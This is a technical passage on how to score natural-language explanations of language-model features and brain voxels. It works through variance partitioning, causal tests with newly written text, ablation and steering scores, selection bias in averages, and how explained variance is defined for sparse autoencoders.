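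Comparing an explanation with a table of token averages still doesn't reveal whether the two predict the same things. Variance partitioning addresses this by fitting them separately and together. Suppose that we use regression to predict a feature's activation on new text and get these values of R²:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Token averages | 0.30 |
| Simulator's predictions from the explanation | 0.35 |
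| Both | 0.40 |

The explanation adds 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 to what the tokens explain, which is its unique variance. The tokens add 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 to the explanation. The remaining 0.30 + 0.35 − 0.40 = 0.25 is shared variance. By the measure Ω, the tokens account for 0.25/0.35, or 71%, of what the explanation explains. Subtracting the tokens' score from the explanation's would give 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, which understates what the explanation adds.

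Researchers often draw these numbers as two overlapping circles, which suggests that the shared 0.25 is a definite part of the feature's activity that both predictors describe. The formula for two predictors shows why this is too simple. If r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the activation and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then

R²(both) = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

With r₁² = 0.30 and r₂² = 0.35, two different values of r₁₂ give a joint R² of 0.40:

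| Correlation between the predictors | Weight on token averages | Weight on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | −1.38 | 1.96 |

The weights are for variables that all have a standard deviation of 1. The circles would look the same in both cases, but in the second the predictors are almost copies of each other, and the regression gets its extra accuracy by subtracting one from the other and magnifying the small difference.

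On their own, the token averages correlate with the activation at +0.55, so the negative weight doesn't mean that the feature is less active on tokens with a high average. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn that a weight reflects what a predictor contributes alongside the model's other predictors, not how well it predicts by itself. In one of their examples, a voxel contains no information about what a person sees but shares its noise with an informative voxel. It gets a substantial negative weight because subtracting it cancels the noise. Penalties such as the one in ridge regression also change the weights, so the weights are a poor guide to which property a voxel or feature responds to.

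### When the overlap is negative

The "stop" feature shows how badly the circles can fail. In the 10,000 passages from before, 100 have "stop" after a negation and activate the feature, and 300 have other uses such as "bus stop". One predictor marks all 400 passages with "stop" and explains 0.24 of the variance. A second marks only the 300 other uses and explains about 0.0003. But the first minus the second matches the feature exactly, so together they explain all the variance. The "shared" variance is therefore 0.24 + 0.00 − 1 = −0.76.

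Shared variance can be negative, which the overlap between two circles can't show. This happens when two predictors together explain more variance than the sum of what each explains alone. Statisticians call this suppression, because the second predictor suppresses the errors of the first. An explanation such as "'stop', but not in 'bus stop' and the like" relies on it. Anyone who tested the two halves of that explanation separately would discard the second.

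In *Variance explained by different model components*, Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen calculate that shared variance is negative for half of all possible combinations of the three correlations. Real predictors don't come from all combinations equally often, so this fraction doesn't estimate how often shared variance is negative in practice. They conclude that explained variance is a fixed quantity that can be divided among predictors only when the predictors are uncorrelated.

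They also simulated brain data to see which tests correctly identify the components in it. Testing each component alone produced false positives, because a component can predict the data just by being correlated with the real one. Removing one component from the full model, which is how unique variance is calculated, produced false negatives. In that simulation, the real component was an interaction between two others, and the remaining components could explain some of the same variance.

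Their alternative is to fit every combination of components and compare the resulting models. With an explanation and a token table as predictors, there are only four combinations: neither, the explanation alone, the token table alone, and both. In their simulations, the two most reliable methods were choosing the combination that did best across the whole group of subjects and Bayesian averaging over the combinations.

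### Removing the overlap first

The residual method removes the overlap before predicting the activation. A researcher predicts the simulator's output from the token averages, subtracts this prediction from the output, and tests whether the remainder still predicts the activation. With only two predictors and ordinary regression, this gives the unique variance. In the example with a correlation of 0.63, the remainder explains 0.10 of the variance.

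With ridge regression, the penalty can leave some of the overlap in the remainder. If it shrinks the weight in the first step from 0.63 to 0.50, the remainder still contains some of the token averages and explains 0.16. The explanation then gets credit for 0.06 that the token averages could have explained.

Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*, found this kind of problem in scans of people reading stories. The 985 word-meaning properties predicted activity in the visual cortex, presumably because words with different meanings also look different on a screen. Counts of the 26 letters accounted for most of this prediction under either method. With 4,028 properties of visual motion in place of the letter counts, variance partitioning removed more of the prediction than the residual method, and the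 ridge version removed the least. On simulated data, variance partitioning slightly overestimated the unique variance, and the residual method tended to underestimate it.

Variance partitioning therefore seems the safer default for explanations. It needs only three scores, and suppression is easy to notice when the shared part is negative. The correlation between the two predictors is still worth reporting, because the three scores alone can't distinguish the two cases in the table of weights.

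### What the meaning adds to the words

For an explanation, the most useful of these numbers is what it adds to the words it names. On the 10,000 passages, the average activation for each word explains 0.24 of the "stop" feature's variance. Three explanations compare with it as follows:

| Explanation | R² alone | R² with word averages | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
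| "stop" after "don't" | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| "stop" after a negation | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

The first explanation adds nothing, however well it scores on a favourable sample. The second adds a lot because it correctly describes a context that the word averages can't represent.

An explanation can be right even if it adds nothing to the baseline. If a feature is active on every "stop", then "the word 'stop'" is the right explanation, but it can't improve on the table's predictions. The result also depends on which baseline is used. A table of word pairs predicts this feature perfectly, so even the best explanation would add nothing to it. But that table would need an entry for every negation, while the explanation covers them all in four words.

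A researcher can measure this difference by including words in the test that were missing from the text used to build the table. Nastase mentions a similar test for brain data, in which the training and test sets have no words in common. For a feature that responds to the names of months, a researcher could build the table from text without "November". The table would then provide no basis for predicting a high activation on that word, but a simulator given the explanation "names of months" would still have one.

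## Testing an explanation with newly written text and interventions

Testing an explanation on words the baseline has never seen still relies on naturally occurring text, in which many properties occur together. A story that names a city usually also describes how to get around in it, so a voxel that responds to place names will also appear to respond to directions.

Suppose that 1,000 natural passages include 50 with both place names and directions, three with only place names, three with only directions, and the rest with neither. If a feature is active exactly when a passage contains a place name, the wrong explanation, "directions", has a correlation of 0.94 with its activity. Only six passages distinguish the two explanations, which would be far too few for a noisy voxel. A researcher could instead write 50 passages with place names and no directions, and 50 with directions and no place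 names. On these, the correlation is −1 for the wrong explanation and 1 for the right one.

### Writing stories for single voxels

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, applied this idea to the brain. Their method has five steps:

1. **Fit.** Three people had each listened to about 20 hours of stories. The researchers fitted two encoding models to every voxel, using activations from two different language models (LLaMA and OPT) as stimulus properties.
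2. **Summarise.** They ran the LLaMA-based encoding model on a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words. GPT-4 read 30 of the 50 phrases with the highest predicted response and proposed five explanations, such as "food preparation".
3. **Check.** GPT-4 wrote new phrases to fit each proposed explanation. The researchers kept the explanation whose phrases led to the highest predicted response.
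4. **Write.** For 17 voxels per person, GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph concentrates on one voxel's explanation.
5. **Scan again.** The same three people read these stories in the scanner. The researchers subtracted each voxel's average response to the other paragraphs from its average response to its own.

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations of the voxel's response over time, and it was significant in each of the three people.

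This rise explains little of the variance in a voxel's response during a story. If a paragraph makes up a share q of the story and raises the response by d standard deviations, the difference between that paragraph and the rest accounts for q(1 − q)d² of the variance. With 17 equally long paragraphs and d = 0.198, that is about 0.2%. Most of the remaining variance is noise or responses to other things. Because noise averages out over a paragraph, it makes the estimate of the rise less certain but doesn't make the expected rise smaller.

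In the second round of scans, the average rise for the person who read the most stories was 0.26 standard deviations, while the encoding model had predicted 1.49. Anyone who had stopped after the third step would have greatly overestimated how well the explanations work.

### How high could the response go?

Antonello and colleagues compare the rise with a "driving ceiling", which they put at 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations for most voxels. They compute it as

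ceiling = (r / √reliability) × predicted rise

Here r is the correlation between the encoding model's predictions and the voxel's response during the new stories. The reliability is for a single playing, and the researchers estimated it from ten playings of an ordinary story. Dividing r by the square root of the reliability is the usual correction for noise in the recording.

For the voxel with the explanation "measurements", r is 0.31 and the reliability is 0.19, so the corrected correlation is 0.31/√0.19, or 0.71. Multiplying this by the encoding model's predicted rise of 1.71 gives a ceiling of about 1.2. The measured rise was 0.79, about two thirds of the ceiling.

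The predicted rise of 1.71 already includes an adjustment. On the new stories, which are packed with the relevant words, the encoding model often predicts responses more than ten standard deviations from the average, and no voxel responds that strongly. The researchers therefore cap the predictions at a limit they choose, and the result depends heavily on this choice. They report these averages for the 17 voxels of one person:

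| Cap on predictions (standard deviations) | Average ceiling | Measured rise as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 32% |
| None | 0.95 | 28% |

Even with the lowest cap, only seven of the 17 ceilings lie between 0.4 and 0.7.

This ceiling is roughly the rise one would expect if the encoding model were as accurate as its corrected correlation suggests and its predictions varied as much as the voxel's signal, so a voxel can exceed it. The voxel for "negativity" did, with a rise of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.03 at the lowest cap. The ceiling also falls when the encoding model is wrong. For the voxel labelled "time", the model predicted a rise of 1.73, but its predictions correlated at only 0.08 with the new scans, so the ceiling is 0.32. The measured rise of 0.16 therefore looks like half of what was possible, but the real problem may be a poor model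 of that voxel. The corrected correlation is above 1 for two other voxels, another sign of how uncertain these estimates are.

### Why some explanations failed

The stories don't seem to be the problem. Antonello and colleagues had a language model rate how well each paragraph matched its explanation, and the ratings were almost unrelated to the size of the rise (average correlation −0.05).

Agreement between the two encoding models was a much better guide. For each voxel, the researchers correlated the two models' predictions over all the phrases in the original stories and called the result the stability score. Voxels with higher scores tended to show a larger rise in all three people. If models based on different stimulus properties rank the phrases differently, at least one ranking is wrong, and the explanation GPT-4 derived from it may be wrong too. However, both models learned from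 the same scans, so problems in the data can lead them to make the same mistake.

The success rate of 41 in 51 applies to favourable cases, because the researchers picked each person's 17 voxels from the 40 with the highest stability scores. When they searched the prefrontal cortex for small regions with stable explanations, the new stories significantly raised the response in 47 of 73 regions in one person but only 21 of 128 in another.

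The new scans also provide a check on the weights of ordinary encoding models. Antonello and colleagues matched explanations with single words from the list of 985 used by Huth and colleagues, such as "measurements" with "measure". They then compared each word's weight map with the map of responses to the matching paragraphs. The average correlation was 0.25 in one person and 0.09 in another, and only the first was significant. Microsoft describes the agreement with maps from the yes-or-no questions as generally positive. Weights fitted to natural stories seem to be a rough guide to how the brain responds when someone changes the text on purpose.

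### Separating three areas that respond to places

Three brain areas are known to respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. Antonello and colleagues explained each area separately and got different explanations ("travel and location names", "scenes and settings", "direction and location descriptions"), but the paragraphs written for any one area raised the response in all three.

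They then searched for explanations that would raise one area's response and lower the other two. The stories for these explanations left out whatever normally accompanies the property, so stories about directions, for example, contained no place names. In the first participant, "location names" selectively raised the response of the retrosplenial cortex, and "unappetizing foods" that of the parahippocampal place area. "Spatial positioning and directions", meant to selectively raise the occipital place area's response, raised the response in all three areas. In a second participant, all three attempts worked.

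The explanation about unappetizing food describes what distinguishes the parahippocampal place area from two similar areas. The area still responds mainly to scenes, so nobody would conclude that it exists to process unappetizing food. An explanation of how an area differs from others can be correct even if a different explanation correctly summarises what the area responds to.

The same search can support a claim that areas are alike. For five language regions, the researchers found no stories that raised activity in one while suppressing it in the others. This is evidence for similarity only to the extent that their search would have found such stories if they existed.

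### Voxels that respond to several things

A successful test shows that the property in the explanation can raise the response, but it doesn't rule out other properties that can do the same, as Antonello and colleagues point out. When they predicted each voxel's response from the single best yes-or-no question, the average correlation was about half that of the full encoding model, and the full model did better in 79% of voxels.

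They also tested two different explanations for each of some voxels, and usually only one raised the voxel's response. They suspect their method relies too much on the phrases with the highest predicted responses, which may all concern just one of the voxel's several topics.

Explanations can also be too narrow. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", and its response rose during the birthday paragraphs, but the researchers think it more plausibly responds to social gatherings in general. The birthday paragraphs fit both explanations, since every birthday party is a gathering, so telling them apart would take stories about other gatherings, such as weddings and business meetings.

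Related topics also appear together in newly written text. A language model asked for a paragraph on food preparation will probably also mention hands, heat and kitchens. In a further experiment, the researchers wrote paragraphs that combined the explanations of two unrelated voxels, and both voxels generally responded. This makes it less likely that an explanation works only because the voxel responds to something that usually accompanies the topic, but each new pairing rules out only some of the alternatives.

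### One method for voxels and parts of a language model

The second and third steps come from SASC ("summarize and score"), which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, designed for anything that turns a text into a number. That includes a neuron in a language model as well as a fitted model of a voxel. The score is

[average f(matching text) − average f(unrelated text)] / σ

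where f is the number in question and σ is its standard deviation. A score of 1 means that text written from the explanation raises f by one standard deviation.

Atkinson and Feucht summarise a comparison between voxels and BERT features found with an early relative of the SAE. Explanations of voxels scored much lower than explanations of features in BERT's early layers, and about as high as explanations of features in its middle layers. A larger share of the explanations concerned actions, movement and relationships for voxels than for BERT features.

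The score directly tests an explanation of a BERT feature, because f is the feature itself. For a voxel, f is the encoding model, so a high score shows only that the explanation describes that model well. The brain's response can still differ greatly from the model's prediction, as it did when the predicted rise was 1.49 and the measured rise was 0.26. This problem doesn't arise for an AI feature, whose response is measured directly, and each test takes one run of the AI model instead of an hour in a scanner.

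### Writing text for an AI feature

Because a feature's activation has no trial noise, even two sentences can be informative. Researchers can write a minimal pair, two texts that differ in as little as possible, and see whether the activation changes. For the "stop" feature from earlier sections, three short sentences are enough to tell three explanations apart:

| Sentence | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" | "stop" after a negation | Feature |
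|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't stop." | active | active | active | active |
| "Please do stop." | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| "You can't stop." | active | inactive | active | active |

Only the explanation in the fourth column gets all three right. "Do" and "don't" also differ by an apostrophe, so a careful researcher would add "never stop". Like near misses, such pairs can refute an explanation but don't show how often it fails in ordinary text.

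*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on a larger scale. For each of 300 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. Testing the neurons on these sentences gave the precision of 0.64 mentioned earlier. To measure recall, the researchers searched natural text for words that activate each neuron and checked how many fit the explanation. Half of them did. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Higher simulation scores were not associated with better results on this test (the correlation was −0.1), but all 300 neurons had high scores, which left little variation to correlate.

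An AI agent can use the same kind of test to improve its explanations. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent wrote 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, then revised the explanation up to four times. A revision ranked first for 64 to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But if an original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

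### When the feature itself is unreliable

If text written from an explanation fails to activate a feature, either the explanation is wrong or the feature misses cases it should cover. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these possibilities by leaving out the explanation. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate the feature and ask for ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

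They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 are hard to attribute to chance.

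The new passages could have been poor imitations, so people rated some of them without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

One known cause is that SAEs sometimes split a topic unevenly. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific feature activates there instead. This fits with larger SAEs having less sensitive features. Average sensitivity is 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, mostly because they were too rare or stayed inactive on shortened passages, so these averages describe only the more common and simpler features.

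A feature's sensitivity is a useful reference point for judging an explanation, a little like a noise ceiling. If only six in ten close imitations activate the feature, an explanation whose texts activate it six times in ten may be as good as an explanation of that feature can be. An explanation could still exceed this rate, because GPT-4.1-mini may have missed what the examples have in common. If they all contain a negation, for example, a person who noticed this could write passages that activate the feature every time.

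### From what activates a feature to what it does

The tests so far change the text and record the response, so they can't show what the response is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model more likely to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "full stops" predicts its activations perfectly in both cases.

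To study effects, researchers change the feature's activation and watch the output. Bills and colleagues did this with ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, let GPT-2 XL continue its calculation and compared its probabilities for the next token with the original ones. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

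D is the average distance between the altered and the original probabilities. The denominator uses the neuron's average activation on every token, which removes all information about the text. If that changes the output by 0.010 and using the simulator's predictions instead changes it by 0.004, the score is 0.6, meaning that the explanation preserves 60% of what the neuron's variation contributes to the output.

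The formula has the same form as R², but it weights errors by how much they affect the output. Suppose a neuron is equally active on two tokens but affects the output only on the second. An explanation that covers only the second token misses half of the activity but still gets a perfect ablation score. The score also doesn't show how large the effect is, because distances of 0.00010 and 0.00004 also give 0.6. An explanation can even score 1 without mentioning the output, as "full stops" would for either version of OpenAI's neuron, because it predicts the right activations.

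Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly reported correlations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) extends the idea to many features at once. It uses a transcoder, a network that resembles an SAE and imitates part of a language model. A second language model predicts each transcoder feature from its explanation, and the researchers put these predictions into the original model to see whether it still behaves normally.

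### Swapping activations between two sentences

Huang and colleagues test whether a neuron carries the information named in its explanation to the model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers replace a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of sentence pairs for which the answer changes as expected.

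They found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough, so they swapped groups of neurons. For topics such as numbers, verbs and locations, they compared three ways of choosing neurons from a layer: by their explanations, by how closely their activations followed the relevant words, and at random. Neurons chosen by explanation did somewhat better than random ones for numbers and about the same for the other topics. Neurons chosen by activation did far better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

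The information was therefore available, and the explanations were a poor guide to it. But the test is stricter than any the explanations were written for. For example, a neuron may well be active on numbers without helping to convert miles to kilometres, one of the tasks used. Its explanation would be accurate but useless to someone looking for neurons to edit.

### Describing the output

An explanation used to control a model should describe what happens when someone turns the feature up. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares the usual explanations, written from passages that activate the feature, with explanations written from the output words the feature promotes. One method for finding these words multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last layer's output into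 word scores. The other raises the feature's activation and records which words become more likely.

The researchers gave every explanation two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passes if the average activation is higher for the first five. This test is easy to pass, because the average can be higher even if the feature doesn't activate on most of the first five. In the output test, the researchers steer the model by holding the feature at a high activation while it continues openings such as "I think". They do the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then reads the explanation and picks which of the three sets of texts fits it, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

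Explanations from activating passages did better on the input test, and those from output words did better on the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both sources generally gave the best results on both tests. Output scores reached about 66% for SAE features of the model's main stream of activity. If the judge recognises some features and guesses on the rest, that score means it recognised about half of them. For features inside single layers, the output scores of 45 to 50% mean it recognised only a fifth to a quarter.

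A feature's output words can help find text that activates it when an ordinary collection contains none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features listed as "dead" because no known passage activated them, and built prompts from their output words. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the main stream and 9% of those inside single layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one word, so it is unclear how many of these features matter in normal use.

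### Passing one test and failing the other

One feature in the study is active on text about competition in business and finance, and it makes words about war more likely. It seems to help the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The explanation "business competition" would pass the input test, but a judge might not connect it with steered text full of words about war. The explanation "war" would match the steered text but might fail the input test, because sentences about battles may not activate the feature.

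Such mismatches are common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 features. The explanations were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the output words pointed to a broader concept or added a different aspect. The researchers considered only explanations that passed both tests, so the two kinds may match less well for features in general. They also note that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions. Puri and colleagues include both kinds of measure in their framework for this reason.

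A good explanation can still fail an output test. Steering a feature far above its normal range shows what it can do, which may differ from what it usually does. Removing the feature can understate its role, because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for the loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden disruption had also upset other circuits, which made the region look more essential than it was.

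Generative causal testing intervenes only on the input. It shows that text about food preparation raises a voxel's response, and "causal" refers only to that effect. It doesn't show whether the rest of the brain uses the response. Testing that would require intervening in the brain itself, which researchers can rarely do in healthy volunteers with anything like the precision of changing one number in a language model.

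## From one feature to a whole set: selecting, averaging and reporting

So far, each score has described one voxel or feature. A scan has about 100,000 voxels, and an SAE can have more features than that, so papers usually report a summary, such as an average score or the share of features with a good explanation. These summaries depend heavily on which voxels or features the researchers included and how they took the average.

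### Leaving out voxels

Many voxels hardly respond to the stimulus, and researchers often drop them. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, a study of brain areas that respond to scenes, uses each voxel's noise ceiling both to correct its score and to exclude noisy voxels. Excluding voxels this way is legitimate because the ceiling comes from comparing repeated responses with each other, so it doesn't favour the voxels that a model happens to predict well. Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes estimate the ceiling before they fit any model. The average then describes only the reliable voxels, and averages from papers with different cut-offs aren't directly comparable.

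Choosing voxels by the model's own score, by contrast, can produce a high average by chance. Suppose activity in 10,000 voxels is unrelated to a ten-minute test story, which gives 300 images. If we treat the images as independent, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best 5% of these voxels, or 500, will have an average correlation of about 0.12, as high as the average that Benara and colleagues reported for real predictions across all voxels. On a second story, the same 500 voxels would average about zero.

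*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The neurons with low activity now seem to become more active, but some of them had low activity only by chance and would have become more active without any treatment.

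Researchers can find it hard to notice that their own analysis is circular. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, they may spend months alternating between looking at the data and testing it, until they no longer know which came first.

The remedy is to choose with one set of data and score with another. *Brain networks underlying the processing of sound symbolism related to softness perception* located its regions of interest in recordings from an earlier study, then measured activity in those regions in new recordings. For an encoding model, researchers can choose voxels by their scores on held-out blocks of the training stories and report those voxels' scores on the test story.

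Another defence is to narrow the claim. *Monolingual and bilingual language networks in healthy subjects* selects voxels that are active during a task and then looks for correlations among them. The paper acknowledges that voxels following the same task will correlate anyway, and it describes its network as conditional on the task. This is fair when describing a network, but it wouldn't justify the average of 0.12 above, which would disappear on the next story.

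### Keeping only the well-explained features

AI features have no trial noise, so the closest equivalent to a noisy voxel is a feature that is active too rarely to test. Dropping rare features is legitimate for the same reason as dropping noisy voxels, since how often a feature is active doesn't depend on its explanation. But dropping features whose explanations scored badly is circular if the paper then reports the same score for the rest.

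Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one set of features to serve four small language models and compared it with a separate SAE for each model. They scored the explanations with FADE, whose clarity score measures whether text written to fit the explanation activates the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. For their main comparison, they kept only explanations with a clarity of at least 0.9. The average clarity was then 0.95 to 0.98, which is not very informative because the cut-off guaranteed at least 0.9.

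The share of explanations that passed is more informative. It was 4% to 10% for the separate SAEs and 11% for the shared features. If 7.4% of an SAE's features have an average clarity of 0.975 and the rest average 0.3 (an invented figure), the average for the whole SAE is 0.35. Ognev and colleagues report the share next to the scores and warn that it partly reflects the labelling procedure. When they wrote a separate explanation of each shared feature for each of the four models, the share rose to 22%, but each feature then had four chances to get a clear explanation.

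They didn't select on purity, so its values mean more. It averaged only 0.37 to 0.46, even for these unusually clear explanations.

If a score is unreliable, features selected for scoring high will also score lower, on average, when tested again. With the reliability of 0.178 that van der Ben and colleagues found for detection, features that score two standard deviations above average on one draw of passages should average only 0.36 standard deviations above it on the next. Researchers who want to present their best-explained features should therefore score them again on passages that weren't used to choose them.

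### Two ways to average

Suppose a model explains 0.30 of the variance in voxel A, where 0.60 is explainable, and 0.02 in voxel B, where 0.02 is explainable. The normalised scores are 0.50 and 1.00, and their average is 0.75. If we instead divide the total explained variance by the total explainable variance, we get 0.32/0.62, or 0.52.

Both numbers are correct. The average of 0.75 describes a typical voxel and gives B as much influence as A, even though B has almost no signal. The pooled ratio of 0.52 is the share of all explainable variance that the model explains, and it depends almost entirely on A. The pooled ratio is also much less sensitive to errors in a small ceiling:

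| Estimated ceiling of voxel B | Average of the ratios | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In some voxels the first method can't be used at all. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* sets negative estimates of the signal variance to zero, as is common, so some ceilings can be exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* avoids part of the problem by averaging the R² values first and dividing by the ceiling afterwards. (It divides by the lower bound of the ceiling, which makes the result look better than dividing by the upper bound would.)

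The choice between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios matters little when the denominators are similar. Ognev and colleagues report that their shared features retain 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explain. This is a ratio of averages over four models. Averaging the four ratios gives almost the same result, 96.7%, because the separate SAEs all explain between 81% and 87% of the variance.

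A pooled ratio seems better as the main score when voxels have very different ceilings. But it can hide a model's failure on most voxels if the model does well on a few with high ceilings, so a plot of the individual voxel scores should go with it.

### What "explained variance" means for an SAE

The same choice comes up when researchers measure how well an SAE reconstructs a model's internal activity. They often report the fraction of variance unexplained, and two different formulas have gone by that name. Write xₙ for the list of activations at token n, x̂ₙ for the SAE's reconstruction, μ for the average list and N for the number of tokens. Double bars stand for the length of a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The pooled version is

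Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σₙ ‖xₙ − μ‖²

and the per-token version is

(1/N) Σₙ [ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖² ]

Suppose that half of the tokens have a squared distance from the average of 100 and a squared error of 20, and the other half have a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 1.5. The pooled version gives 21.5/101, or 0.21, so the SAE explains 79% of the variance. The per-token version gives (0.2 + 1.5)/2, or 0.85, so the SAE explains 15%.

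Only the pooled version is a true fraction of the variance. In the per-token version, a single token very close to the average can dominate the result. Real SAEs don't usually show such an extreme gap between the two versions, which have been roughly proportional across many SAEs on the same layer. But the ratio differed between layers, so numbers from the two formulas shouldn't appear in the same comparison.

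Other details can matter as much. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports an "explained variance" but notes that the activations are not centred, so the number is the share of their squared length that the SAE recovers. If the average list of activations has a squared length of 80 and the activations have a total variance of 20 around it, a reconstruction that always returns the average would score 0.80 by this measure and 0 by the centred one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up the variance of the errors over all entries and divides by the total variance of the activations. This measure is pooled but ignores any error that is the same on every token.

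A few extreme tokens can also strongly affect a pooled score. Some tokens have activation vectors 10 to 100 times longer than those of any other tokens, so each adds 100 to 10,000 times as much to a sum of squares. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the median. This changed the score by less than 0.03 for four of the five models, but in Qwen3-8B the excluded tokens accounted for most of the error. Reports of such a score should include the formula and say which tokens were excluded.

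### How much do the explanations cover together?

Suppose an SAE reconstructs 80% of the variance in a model's activity, and the explanations capture 25% of the variance of each feature. We can't simply multiply the two and conclude that the explanations cover 20% of the activity.

This is right only if the errors don't overlap. The SAE leaves out 0.20 of the variance, and the simulator's mistakes add 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. If all these errors are uncorrelated, they add up to 0.80, leaving 0.20 explained. Now suppose that there are only two features, which point in the same direction, are uncorrelated with each other and contribute 0.40 each. The errors in their predicted activations then have a variance of 0.30 each, and the total depends on how they correlate:

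| Correlation between the two errors | Total error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.10 | −10% |

Positive correlations between errors are plausible. If a simulator marks every "stop" for several features that each respond to a particular use of the word, it makes the same mistake on each feature. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that part of the SAE's own error can be predicted from the activations with a linear formula, so that error could be correlated with the simulator's errors too.

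The direct test is to have the simulator predict every feature, rebuild the activity from the predictions and measure the error. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, by Paulo and Belrose, comes close to this. Their transcoder replaced one layer of Pythia-160M and had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on any token. The simulator, Llama 3 8B, had to make 327 million predictions to cover every feature on the last token of each of 10,000 passages. Paulo and Belrose measured the error by how much worse the rewritten model predicted the next token.

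When the researchers simulated all the features, the model did about as badly as when they set the transcoder's output to zero, so the explanations together added almost nothing. Simulating a random subset of features did more damage than zeroing, while simulating only the features with the best detection scores did less damage than simulating a random subset. Reporting only the best-scoring features would have made the whole set look much better than it was.

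The main cause was false positives. If the simulator correctly recognises 99% of inactive features, it still marks about 330 of them as active on each token, ten times the true number of active features. Paulo and Belrose measured about 80%, which would mean more than 6,500 false positives per token. They reduced these by adjusting each feature's predictions to have the same distribution as its real activations and keeping only the 32 highest, but this also removed many correct predictions. The rewritten model did beat zeroing when they used a more accurate version of the adjustment, so poor calibration was part of the cause. A current simulator would probably do better than Llama 3 8B, but it would need to mark very few inactive features as active.

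### Describing the whole activation at once

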